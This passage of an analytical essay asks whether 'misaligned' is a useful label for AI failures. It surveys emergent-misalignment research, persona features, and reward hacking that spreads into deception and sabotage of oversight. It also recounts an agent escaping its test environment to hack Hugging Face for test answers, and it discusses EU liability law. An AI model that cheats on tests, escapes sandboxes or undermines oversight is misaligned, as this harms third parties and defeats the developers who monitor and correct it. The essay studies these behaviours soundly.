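Betley and colleagues suggest that what matters is the intent the model perceives behind the answers. The referee objected to the word "perceives", since the model might only be responding to harmless cues in the educational requests. Both accounts fit the comparison with insecure code that was requested, so the experiment doesn't settle what the model learned about anyone's intentions.

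The effect is also uneven. The referee noted that every model except GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 3% of the time or less on a further 48 questions that the researchers had chosen in advance. Betley and colleagues replied that GPT-4.1 scored much higher on these questions, and that the exact rate was not very important because it varied with the model and the question. The exact rate matters little for showing that the effect exists, but a tendency that appears in 3% of answers is little help in predicting what the model will do next.

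Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found a better way to predict which questions would produce bad answers. They recorded a model's internal activity as it processed each question before any narrow fine-tuning, and from this they could predict how well aligned its answer would be after the fine-tuning. The prediction depended on details of the model that the word "misaligned" leaves out.

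Betley and colleagues also don't claim that these models have misaligned goals. They describe the harmful behaviour as "non-goal-directed", and told the referees that it made no important difference whether the model stood to gain or lose points. So the best-studied example of misalignment may not count as misaligned under Christiano's definition, which depends on what a system is trying to do.

### The features behind the behaviour

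The experiments on insecure code show that bad behaviour can spread, but they don't show what inside the model makes it spread. A network's internal activity is a very long list of numbers, which people can't read directly. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break this activity into patterns called features. Only a few of the roughly 2.1 million features are active at any moment. Researchers work out what a feature represents by looking at the text that activates it most strongly.

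Researchers at OpenAI fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, then added each one to the original model's activity, a technique called steering. They kept the ten that produced the most misaligned answers without making more than 10% of the answers incoherent.

The strongest of these features is normally most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the paper calls it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their bad behaviour.

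The feature could also give an early warning of misalignment. When 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, the model scored 0% on the misalignment test, but its toxic persona feature was already more active. Misaligned answers appeared when the share of bad examples was larger.

Wang and colleagues suggest that this happens because a model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining, as it learns to predict text. A character who gives bad medical advice is likely to say other unpleasant things. Making that character more active raises the probability of the bad medical answers used in fine-tuning, so fine-tuning on them strengthens the character, and the model shows its other habits too. The phrase "bad boy persona" even appeared in the written reasoning of some models that OpenAI had rewarded for bad answers.

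This is a real explanation because it shows why insecure code would be connected to praising Nazis. It also explains why the researchers could reverse the effect so easily. Further training on little more than a hundred examples of secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%, and training on correct health advice worked nearly as well. If the bad character was one of many that the model could imitate, a little training could plausibly make another one dominant again.

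But the explanation refers to a character, and there turned out to be more than one. Steering with the toxic persona feature made models recommend breaking the law more often but didn't increase factual errors, whereas steering with a feature connected with sarcasm did produce factual errors. Among the fine-tuned models, those trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. No model's mixture of bad behaviour matched the effect of any single feature.

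Some of the change also came from features that became less active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) examined the 1,000 features whose activity fell most during fine-tuning on bad advice. One of them is most active where the assistant's reply begins and seems to represent the usual helpful assistant. Restoring it reduced misaligned answers to below 1% in every misaligned model tested. But many of the features that best restored good behaviour did little harm when the researchers subtracted them from the original model. OpenAI concluded that these features protect against misalignment, while the persona features drive it.

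Later work reproduced the main result in other models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open-weight models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Between 17% and 35% of their answers to the test questions were misaligned, compared with less than 1% after training on good advice. When a single feature was added to one of the original models, 62% of its answers were misaligned.

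Vetter and colleagues also tested whether almost any feature could produce misaligned answers. For each model, they chose about 30 promising features by reading descriptions of them, and compared these with 50 chosen at random from the features that had shifted most. In the three models for which they give averages, the random features produced misaligned answers at most 0.2% of the time on average, even at their most effective strength, while the chosen features averaged between 2% and 5%. Only about a fifth of the chosen features induced misalignment, but the comparison makes it unlikely that the result is just a side effect of disturbing the network.

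It is harder to establish which feature caused the misalignment in a particular fine-tuned model, because a feature that can produce bad behaviour may not be what produced it in that model. The features that had risen most were not the ones with the strongest effects, and adjusting some features could cause misalignment in a good model but not remove it from a bad one.

Three features in one model also produced different kinds of bad answer to the same question. One produced declarations that everyone should worship the speaker, another strict rules about how men and women should behave, and the third rhetoric about mobilising the masses. Vetter and colleagues do find that most of the features that cause misalignment share the theme of pursuing power and control. That is some evidence for a family of related dispositions, but not for a single one.

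The source of the training text also matters. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. So an explanation based only on the text's subject would be incomplete.

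### Cheating with permission

Developers don't usually train a model on insecure code on purpose, but they may reward cheating by accident. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks, a form of reward hacking, also began to misbehave in other situations, much as models trained on insecure code do. When the training instructions told the model that cheating was allowed, it still cheated, but it misbehaved much less in other situations.

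This resembles Betley and colleagues' comparison of unrequested and requested insecure code. In both comparisons, the model learned to produce the same sort of output, but how it behaved elsewhere depended on whether someone had requested or allowed that output. Permission also changes whether the cheating is misaligned with the instructions. This is perhaps the best evidence that what a model learns depends on how its behaviour relates to the target, and not just on the behaviour itself.

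The technique has limits. In a separate 2025 study, Anthropic found that the instructions most likely to bring out a bad behaviour tended to be the best at stopping it from spreading, but the relationship was too noisy to be a reliable way of choosing instructions. In some cases, longer training weakened the effect.

OpenAI's results on reward hacking were more mixed. Wang and colleagues found that models trained to cheat on real coding tasks scored 0% on their main test for misalignment. But the models deceived users more, made more things up and were more likely to sabotage oversight. Their toxic persona feature was also more active than before the training.

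The 0% depends partly on what the test counts as misalignment. Wang and colleagues define it as malicious intent to harm or control people, or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts. They don't count a wish for more power alone, and they used a stricter judge than Betley and colleagues did. Someone who called the cheating models aligned because of the 0%, and then trusted them to report honestly on their own work, would be mistaken. We also couldn't have predicted from the broad label "misaligned" which kinds of bad behaviour to expect.

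### What models read about AI

If fine-tuning brings out characters that a model learned in pretraining, changing the pretraining text should change how the model behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training four versions of a fairly small model, with 6.9 billion weights. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, they added invented documents, making up about 1% of the training text, that showed AI systems behaving badly for one version and well for the other.

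They then described thousands of situations to each model and asked it to choose between two actions. In one situation, an AI system designing its successor can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to the system's own. The researchers based some questions on articles and wrote the invented documents about situations like the ones in those questions. They based the rest on textbooks and wrote no documents for them. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any later training.

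| Pretraining text | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect, which carried over to the textbook questions, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular situations. The bad examples had a much weaker effect. A model that picked at random between two actions would score 50%, so the rise from 45% to 51% may just mean that its choices became less consistent. The score on the textbook questions did not rise.

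The results changed again after Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same training as assistants. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read good examples made misaligned choices on 9% of the article questions, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. But the model that had read extra examples of bad behaviour also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to remove. In some other versions, where they added the bad examples only towards the end of pretraining, the harmful effect lasted.

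These results show that pretraining text can make a model more or less likely to choose the misaligned action in a written scenario. The models were too weak for the researchers to test how they would act during a long task, and pretraining was too expensive to repeat several times for each version.

Tice and colleagues also tried using good examples in pretraining to protect models against emergent misalignment, but it didn't work. If "misaligned" named a single property, a model that showed much less of it on one test would probably have been harder to corrupt with bad fine-tuning. The failure suggests that a model's choices in these scenarios and its vulnerability to bad fine-tuning have at least partly separate causes.

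### Failures with no consistent aim

All these explanations assume that the bad behaviour has some pattern. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked how much of a model's error is consistent enough to suggest a wrong aim, and how much varies from one attempt to the next. They used a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Two bathroom scales show the difference. The first reads 2 kg too high and then 4 kg too high. On average it reads 3 kg too high, so its bias² is 9. Each reading is 1 kg from that average, so its variance is 1, and its total error is 10. The second scale reads 3 kg too low and then 5 kg too high, so its bias² is 1, its variance is 16, and its total error is 17. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as variance divided by total error, which is 10% for the first scale and 94% for the second. It makes sense to say that the first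 scale reads heavy, but the second is just unreliable.

They applied versions of this measure to models including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, usually running each question at least 30 times. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about how an AI system should behave. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors were. This was partly because they reason longer on harder questions. Even among attempts at the same question, though, errors were more incoherent in the longer attempts than in the shorter ones, while accuracy was about the same.

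In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more coherent errors than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were about as incoherent or more so, though Hägele and colleagues call this trend noisy. They found a clearer trend when they trained small networks to imitate a program that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks got closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell faster than their variance.

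Incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, can rise even when models become less erratic. Suppose a small model has a bias² of 60 and a variance of 40, and a larger one has a bias² of 10 and a variance of 20. The larger model has half the variance, but its incoherence is 67% instead of 40% because its consistent error, measured by bias², is only a sixth as large.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced systems fail at hard tasks, the failures are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. For the tasks they studied, this is a good reason not to attribute every failure to misalignment. If a model gets a science question wrong in five different ways, a hidden aim is a poor explanation of any of them. Averaging several answers may help by reducing variance, but it doesn't reduce bias.

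The conclusion is less secure for systems trained on a bad score. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear right answers and training objectives that they believed were not meaningfully wrong. They point out that when an objective is wrong, the resulting bias could dominate as models become more capable. A more capable model would make fewer random errors but still pursue what the score rewarded.

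The measure can also miss a consistent aim, because whether behaviour counts as bias or variance depends on which outcome we record. A burglar who tries a different window each night shows variance if we record which window he tries, but bias if we record whether he attempts a burglary.

A low rate of bad behaviour raises a similar problem. Suppose a model gives a misaligned answer to a question 20% of the time, and each such answer counts as an error of 1 and any other as 0. The average error is 0.2, so the bias² is 0.2² = 0.04, the variance is 0.16, and the model's incoherence is 80%. Betley and colleagues' version of GPT-4o is roughly in this position, if we ignore the differences between questions. Yet its answers were clearly worse than the original model's, and Wang and colleagues could suppress the same kind of misbehaviour by acting on a feature. Like a loaded die that lands on six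 half the time, a model can be unpredictable on any one attempt and still have a systematic tendency.

A system that scores high for incoherence can still have a disposition. But the high score is evidence against the idea that a single wrong goal controls everything the system does, which some of the most worrying scenarios require.

People also tend to see purpose where there may be none. In 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute compared research on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. Some of the ape researchers took striking examples of signing as evidence of language, but a later study of recordings of a chimpanzee called Nim found that he had often copied his teachers' signs. The Institute's researchers warned that work on scheming could repeat the mistakes of the ape research, which relied too much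 on anecdotes, attributed human traits too readily and lacked a strong theory.

Research on emergent misalignment is less open to this criticism, because it compares models with controls and tests causes by changing them. But people still choose names such as "toxic persona" by reading examples and deciding what they have in common. Vetter and colleagues' results with random features show that these judgements help to find features that matter, but they don't show that the model contains anything much like a person.

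### One property or several

Researchers disagree about how clear the term "misalignment" is. The referee in the *Peer Review File* complained that it is "not a particularly well-defined term". The supplementary notes to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* call it "straightforward", because the models' answers are clearly not aligned with human values. Both can be right, since we can see without a definition that something is wrong with a model that praises Nazis, but we need one to decide whether a model that cheats on its tests and scores 0% for malice has the same problem.

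The evidence fits several related dispositions better than a single one. Emergent misalignment meets all three standards for an explanation reasonably well, since researchers can partly predict it, have found features that control it and can reverse it. But those features produce different kinds of bad behaviour. Reward hacking can lead to deception without obvious malice, and pretraining that improved a model's choices didn't protect it from bad fine-tuning. Many failures on hard tasks show no stable pattern, so calling them misaligned doesn't help explain them.

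Saying that a system behaves as it does because it is misaligned is like saying that a patient is tired because of anaemia. This explains something, since the patient could have been tired for other reasons. But anaemia can come from a lack of iron, from bleeding or from an inherited disease, and iron tablets help with only some of these. "Misaligned" is less informative than "anaemic", because a blood test can confirm anaemia and there is no agreed equivalent for misalignment.

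An engineer whose model has deleted a customer's files can look for a more informative explanation than "the model is misaligned". The engineer can run the same task 30 times to see how often the model deletes files, and give it different tasks to see whether it also hides mistakes or ignores other instructions. If it does, the engineer can compare the model's internal features with those of an earlier version, and test whether changing the features that differ stops both the deletions and the other behaviour. If the model deletes files only when a folder has an ambiguous name, the engineer should report that instead of calling the model misaligned.

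## What the word tells the public, officials and courts

An engineer can find and report that a model deletes files only when a folder has an ambiguous name. Customers, officials and judges rarely get that much detail. They often have to work out from a single word in a headline or company statement whether something broke, whether the system meant to do harm, and who should be held responsible.

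Suppose a robot lawnmower cuts down a neighbour's tulips. If the manufacturer says the mower malfunctioned, the neighbour will probably imagine a worn part or a dead sensor and expect a repair. If the manufacturer says the software has a bug, she will expect an update and may blame a programmer. Neither word suggests that the mower wanted to cut the tulips. Saying that it "went rogue" suggests that the mower disobeyed and that the manufacturer is a victim too.

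People may interpret "misaligned" differently when it describes an AI-controlled mower that cuts down flowers. Someone who knows the word from cars may picture a crooked blade that a mechanic could adjust in an hour. Someone who has read about AI takeovers may picture a mower that has its own plans. A researcher might mean only that the mower learned to cut as large an area as possible because the manufacturer chose to reward it for that and not for sparing flowers. In that case, no part needs replacing, and the mower wasn't trying to destroy the flowers.

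### The agent that "went rogue"

In July 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the hidden answers to a test it was taking. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit known software vulnerabilities, and had loosened some of their usual safeguards. The agent got out of the test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems over the internet.

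Some news reports made this sound like a revolt. In *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, Cameron (2026) wrote that the agent "ran amok" and freed itself from confinement. Reuters also used "rogue" in a headline, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026).

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, asked experts whether it was fair to call the agent "rogue". Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, thought it wasn't, because the agent "was asked to do something, and it did it". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, accepted the word if it means only that the agent went far beyond what OpenAI intended, and not that it had developed malicious goals. But he disagreed that the agent had simply followed its instructions, since hacking another company was clearly not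 an acceptable way to complete the task.

Hobbhahn seems to be right about the agent. OpenAI wanted to know whether its models could solve the problems, and stolen answers don't show that. But few readers of a headline will understand "rogue" in his careful sense. The word also draws attention away from OpenAI's precautions, which several of the experts criticised. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, said OpenAI should probably have cut the test environment off from the rest of the world. Stephen Casper of Harvard said the environment appeared poorly isolated and monitored.

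In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI says it first understood the break-in primarily as a security issue but later concluded that the models had resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". The later description is more useful in one way, because it suggests a different repair. Closing the hole that the agent escaped through would deal with a security issue, but a model that tends to steal answers may find another hole, so OpenAI would also have to change what the model learns. However, the phrase "misaligned strategies" doesn't mention the people who trained the models or set up the test.

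Journalists have been wary of the word. OpenAI used it for another incident, in which an agent hijacked a German wiki forum, and *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* (Collins, 2026) put "misalignment" in quotation marks.

In 2025, companies sometimes used plainer language. OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" with GPT-4o, so readers could see who had done what. xAI blamed one of Grok's outbursts on an "unauthorized modification", which suggests a specific fault but also implies that whoever was responsible acted without the company's approval.

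### Whom people blame

Several studies have examined how people assign blame when an AI system does harm. They used stories about AI and did not test the word "misaligned", so they are only indirect evidence of what the word suggests to people.

In the first experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants read about a user who gave an AI system a harmless goal. The system chose harmful means to achieve it and caused financial losses. Participants judged the AI more severely than the user on every measure, including blame and how far each could have foreseen the result. Of their explanations, 26% mentioned intent or foreseeability and 20% mentioned autonomy. This suggests that some people will treat an AI system as capable of intending harm even if nobody tells them it "went rogue". But the participants compared only the user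 and the AI, so the result doesn't show that they would have excused the developer.

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment with stories based on real AI failures. Participants judged the AI more harshly when it had done something immoral, but judged its programmers, its users and the organisation responsible for it no more harshly. This is closer to what critics of "misaligned" fear, although blaming the AI more does not seem to have made participants blame the people less.

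In interviews for *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), people who considered examples of AI systems behaving badly often also blamed the user, for carrying on a pointless argument or not switching to another model. Others blamed the programmer, whom they saw as the cause of anything the system does. Even people who knew little about AI did this.

Whether people may blame an AI system can affect who pays for the harm. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* compares how mock jurors divide fault before and after researchers remove the AI as an option. Suppose jurors first assign 35% of the fault to a developer, 40% to its AI system and 25% to an injured customer. The AI system can't pay damages, so the jurors must reassign its 40%. If they assign it all to the developer, the customer still bears 25% and recovers three quarters of her losses. If they assign it all to the customer, she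 bears 65%, and in many American states a victim who bears more than half of the fault recovers nothing.

Researchers could test without much difficulty whether the word "misaligned" changes whom people hold responsible. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), participants rank the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system by responsibility in everyday situations, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving the wrong opening hours. Researchers could use the same ranking with identical stories, telling some participants that the chatbot "malfunctioned" and others that it "was misaligned" or "went rogue".

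### Definitions that look for a malfunction

Officials also have to decide which events count as AI incidents, and some of their definitions seem to assume that something departed from a plan. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, to report serious incidents. It defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

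The Act does not define "incident" or "malfunctioning". The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance. It interprets a malfunction as any function "not performing as intended", or a failure to achieve the performance stated in the provider's technical documentation. This definition of malfunction is about as broad as the one in the International AI Safety Report, which includes loss of control, but it still requires a departure from what somebody intended or promised.

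One of the Commission's examples is a recruitment system that discards highly qualified candidates because of their gender. If the provider promised a fair ranking, the system malfunctioned. But suppose the provider promised only to find the applicants most similar to the company's past hires, who were mostly men. The system could then discard women and still perform as documented.

The Commission would probably still want a report, because it lists excluding candidates by gender as an example of a reportable breach of fundamental rights. It also says not to draw a strict distinction between an incident and a malfunction. But a provider reluctant to report could argue that nothing had deviated from the plan.

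The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) avoids this problem. Its paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system leads to harm. On this definition, the recruitment system causes an incident however well it works. The definition also covers misuse and harm from the interaction of several systems. Perset and Aranda say that their definition of a serious incident aligns with the one then proposed for the AI Act, but the words "development" and "use" are an important difference. Car engineers address the same problem with a separate standard, ISO 21448, for hazards in which nothing malfunctions.

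The European Commission has time to improve its wording. Its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the start of the reporting duty, but the EU has since delayed a core part of the AI Act. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, now gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for systems covered by product safety laws.

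### A running coach that does what it was trained to do

Courts will soon have to consider such cases under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) explicitly counts software as a product, and applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. Each member state has to write the rules into national law, but Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reported on 4 December that the Austrian government had not yet put a bill before parliament.

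Suppose a company starts selling a chatbot in January 2027 that coaches beginner runners, planning their sessions and answering their questions. The company trained it on users' ratings, and eager runners tend to give low ratings to advice to rest. One customer tells the chatbot three times that her shin hurts, and each time it praises her commitment and suggests a gentler run. She has a stress fracture. The bone eventually breaks, and she needs surgery.

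The training went as planned, with genuine ratings and no bug in the program, and the coach learned to give answers that users liked. If the company wanted to keep its customers healthy, the coach is misaligned with the company's intentions. If it wanted only good ratings, the coach is aligned with the company's intentions but not with its customers' interests.

To get compensation, the customer doesn't have to settle this or prove that the company was careless. Under the directive, a product is defective if it "does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect". A court would consider how the company presented and designed the coach, how people could be expected to use it and what its intended users needed. Beginners often get sore shins and can be expected to ask a running coach about them. The directive covers her injury because it applies to personal injury, including medically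 recognised psychological harm. If the bad advice had cost her only a race entry fee, she would have no claim under the directive.

She does have to prove that the coach was defective and that the defect caused her injury. Under the directive, a court must presume a defect if she shows that "an obvious malfunction" caused the harm during ordinary or foreseeable use. A phone charger that explodes would surely qualify, as would a coach that controlled her treadmill and suddenly ran it at full speed. But friendly advice to try a gentle run doesn't look like a malfunction, and the company could show that thousands of users had rated similar advice highly.

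So the shortcut works well for products that visibly break down but badly for ones that reliably do the wrong thing. If the customer's claim is plausible, the court can also order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which might include its ratings and test results, and must presume a defect if the company fails to do so. The court must also presume a defect if the customer shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for her to prove. The company may try to rebut any of these presumptions.

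The company could also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. That would be difficult in 2027, because OpenAI publicly described in 2025 how rewards based on users' ratings may have encouraged flattery. If the customer had ignored a doctor's advice to stop running, the court might reduce her compensation.

Calling the coach "misaligned" would not decide the case for either side. The company could use the word to admit that it had wanted the coach to behave differently. But the court has to consider what customers were entitled to expect, so a coach that did exactly what its maker wanted could still be defective.

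### Manufacturing defects and design defects

American courts commonly distinguish manufacturing defects from design defects. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, such as a new car whose starter motor is missing some teeth. It has a design defect if the design itself is unsafe, such as a gas range designed without an adequate heat shield. A manufacturing defect corresponds roughly to a point of failure, and a design defect to a design error.

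The running coach fits the second type, because every copy gives the same sort of advice and the company trained it as planned. In many states, the customer would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm. Her lawyer could suggest that physiotherapists should have rated the answers about pain, or that the coach should have told anyone with persistent pain to see a doctor. Both changes would have been fairly cheap. A customer who sued over a chatbot's occasional false statements might find it harder to point to an equally useful alternative that never made them.

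The version of GPT-2 that OpenAI trained with a reversed reward is harder to classify. It departed from the intended design, which sounds like a manufacturing defect, but every copy would have had the same weights. If a company sold such a model, one lawyer could argue that the training run was like a factory mistake, and another that the finished weights were the design. The classification could matter because American manufacturers are generally liable for manufacturing defects even if they were careful.

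The distinction matters less under the EU directive, which applies a single test of safety and lists design among the things a court should consider. Under the directive, a product is not defective merely because a better one exists or comes out later.

The directive would not help Hugging Face, however, because only natural persons, not companies, can claim compensation under it. This is one reason the argument about further rules continues. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want new liability rules, while Arba Kokalari of the centre-right says the AI Act is enough. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, argued that nobody calls a phone charger innovative if it explodes in your house,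 and that we hold its manufacturer liable.

Her comparison is persuasive about who should pay, but it could mislead people about what to look for. An exploding charger has plainly malfunctioned, while many harmful AI systems are more like the gas range, which does harm while working as designed. Her conclusion doesn't depend on this difference, because manufacturers can also be liable for bad designs.

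It is also unclear how far existing law covers harm done while a company tests an unreleased model, which is part of the debate described in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). The EU's AI Office has been investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other companies, but *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents. Formal proceedings could begin in December 2026 and lead to fines of up to 3% of annual sales, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

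### One label for several causes

Writers often divide AI disasters into misuse, misalignment and accidents. In misuse, the people involved wanted the bad outcome. In misalignment, the AI aimed for it but its creators did not want it. In an accident, nobody in power wanted it and it happened through error. In *Misalignment and misuse*, Grace (2020) argues that a realistic disaster could be all three.

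In Grace's example, Bob is deciding whether to buy an AI system that plans business strategy and would make his struggling company thrive. He suspects that if people keep buying such systems, the systems will control everything within several hundred years, but he buys one anyway, much as companies buy petrol vehicles despite climate change. Eventually the systems devote all the resources in the universe to keeping 21st-century businesses going. This outcome sounds like misalignment because it fits the AI systems' goals, but it also sounds like misuse because Bob knowingly chose it, and like an accident because legislators may have left the choice to him by mistake.

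The running coach is a smaller case of this kind. The company chose to train on ratings because satisfied customers renew their subscriptions, the model learned to please customers, and regulators may never have thought about it. Grace's argument is a good reason not to make investigators pick one category. They could still use the categories as a checklist, asking what people wanted, what the system had learned and who made a mistake.

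Bob doesn't want a worthless future and only accepts it to have a good business, which could be a reason not to count his choice as misuse. But if we don't count it, the three categories leave only the AI and the legislators to blame, although the disaster could not have happened without customers like Bob.

Grietzer (2024), writing for the AI Objectives Institute, a research organisation, objects to the idea of a single "alignment problem". People use that name for at least six problems:

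1. Preventing AI systems from taking over.
2. Making their reasoning intelligible to people.
3. Getting them to solve problems as specified.
4. Protecting people's ability to act for themselves.
5. Teaching AI systems what people value.
6. Securing good long-term outcomes for society.

Grietzer argues that anyone who treats one of these as the whole problem relies on a theory of how the others depend on it, and that the shared name hides this theory. For example, a view that took shape at the University of California, Berkeley, in the late 2010s put the fifth problem at the centre. It implied that a system with human values would not try to take over and would almost guarantee a good future. Grietzer replies that people can treat their friends well without fully knowing what those friends care about, and that a system could understand human values without caring about them.

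The essay also claims that talk of alignment obscures the influence of markets and institutions on AI. This criticism is fair if such talk makes people look only at the model. Teaching the running coach more about injuries might achieve little if the company kept releasing whichever version brought in the most renewals. But Grietzer also warns against the opposite mistake of looking only at present harms and missing the more technical risks.

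These criticisms apply more to "the alignment problem" than to the claim that a particular system is misaligned with a stated target. That claim doesn't require a theory of how all six problems fit together. But officials often leave out the target. Jha and colleagues point out that the AI Act refers to "alignment with human intent" without distinguishing between concepts of alignment. Testing a system for bias against some groups requires very different methods from testing whether it can copy itself, so an official who orders an alignment audit without saying what to test for may get the wrong one.

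Critics also worry that the word shifts blame from developers to their systems. "The model was misaligned" doesn't mention a company, and many people don't know that developers choose what a model is rewarded for, so they may not ask who was responsible. When a car's brakes are worn, people ask who should have replaced them, because most know that somebody has to maintain brakes. The shift is more likely in public opinion than in a European court, because the Product Liability Directive allows claims against manufacturers, importers and various other businesses, but not against the AI system itself.

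### Other ways to say it

The best defence of "misaligned" is that it can correct the idea of a malicious machine. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, tells policymakers that the point is not that today's systems are "conscious, evil, or plotting against humans", and calls misalignment a natural risk of the way companies currently develop AI. This is useful to officials who would otherwise look for a malfunction or malicious intent.

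But CSIS took several paragraphs to explain this, and a headline has room only for the word. CSIS's definition is also very broad, covering any behaviour that diverges from what developers or users intended. One of its examples is a model's advice to walk to a car wash to avoid traffic, which overlooks that the car has to get there too.

To make up for this breadth, CSIS distinguishes three degrees of seriousness. The mildest is ordinary error. Next is strategic misalignment, in which a model breaks a rule or hides something because that helps it reach an objective. The most serious would be a lasting aim incompatible with human safety or control, which CSIS says no study has demonstrated in a deployed frontier model. CSIS wants an American standards body to develop common templates for classifying and reporting misaligned behaviour. Such templates would probably help officials more than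 a new word would, especially if they included a field for what the developer did.

Jha and colleagues recommend qualified terms, such as "preference alignment" for whether a system has desirable preferences. They also want researchers to say where a harm came from, for instance biased training data or malicious use. Their terms should help specialists but would mean little to a newspaper reader. Grietzer is suspicious even of adding the term "institutional alignment", because it suggests that good institutions exist to carry out a goal fixed in advance. Grietzer prefers the "capabilities" approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, who judge institutions by what people are actually able to do and be.

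For the public, a plain sentence may work better than any label. "The company trained its AI running coach on users' ratings, and the coach learned to tell injured people to keep running" tells readers that no part broke, that the coach meant no harm and that the company chose the ratings. But someone has to investigate before anyone can write that sentence. When the Hugging Face story broke, OpenAI itself still thought it was dealing mainly with a security issue.
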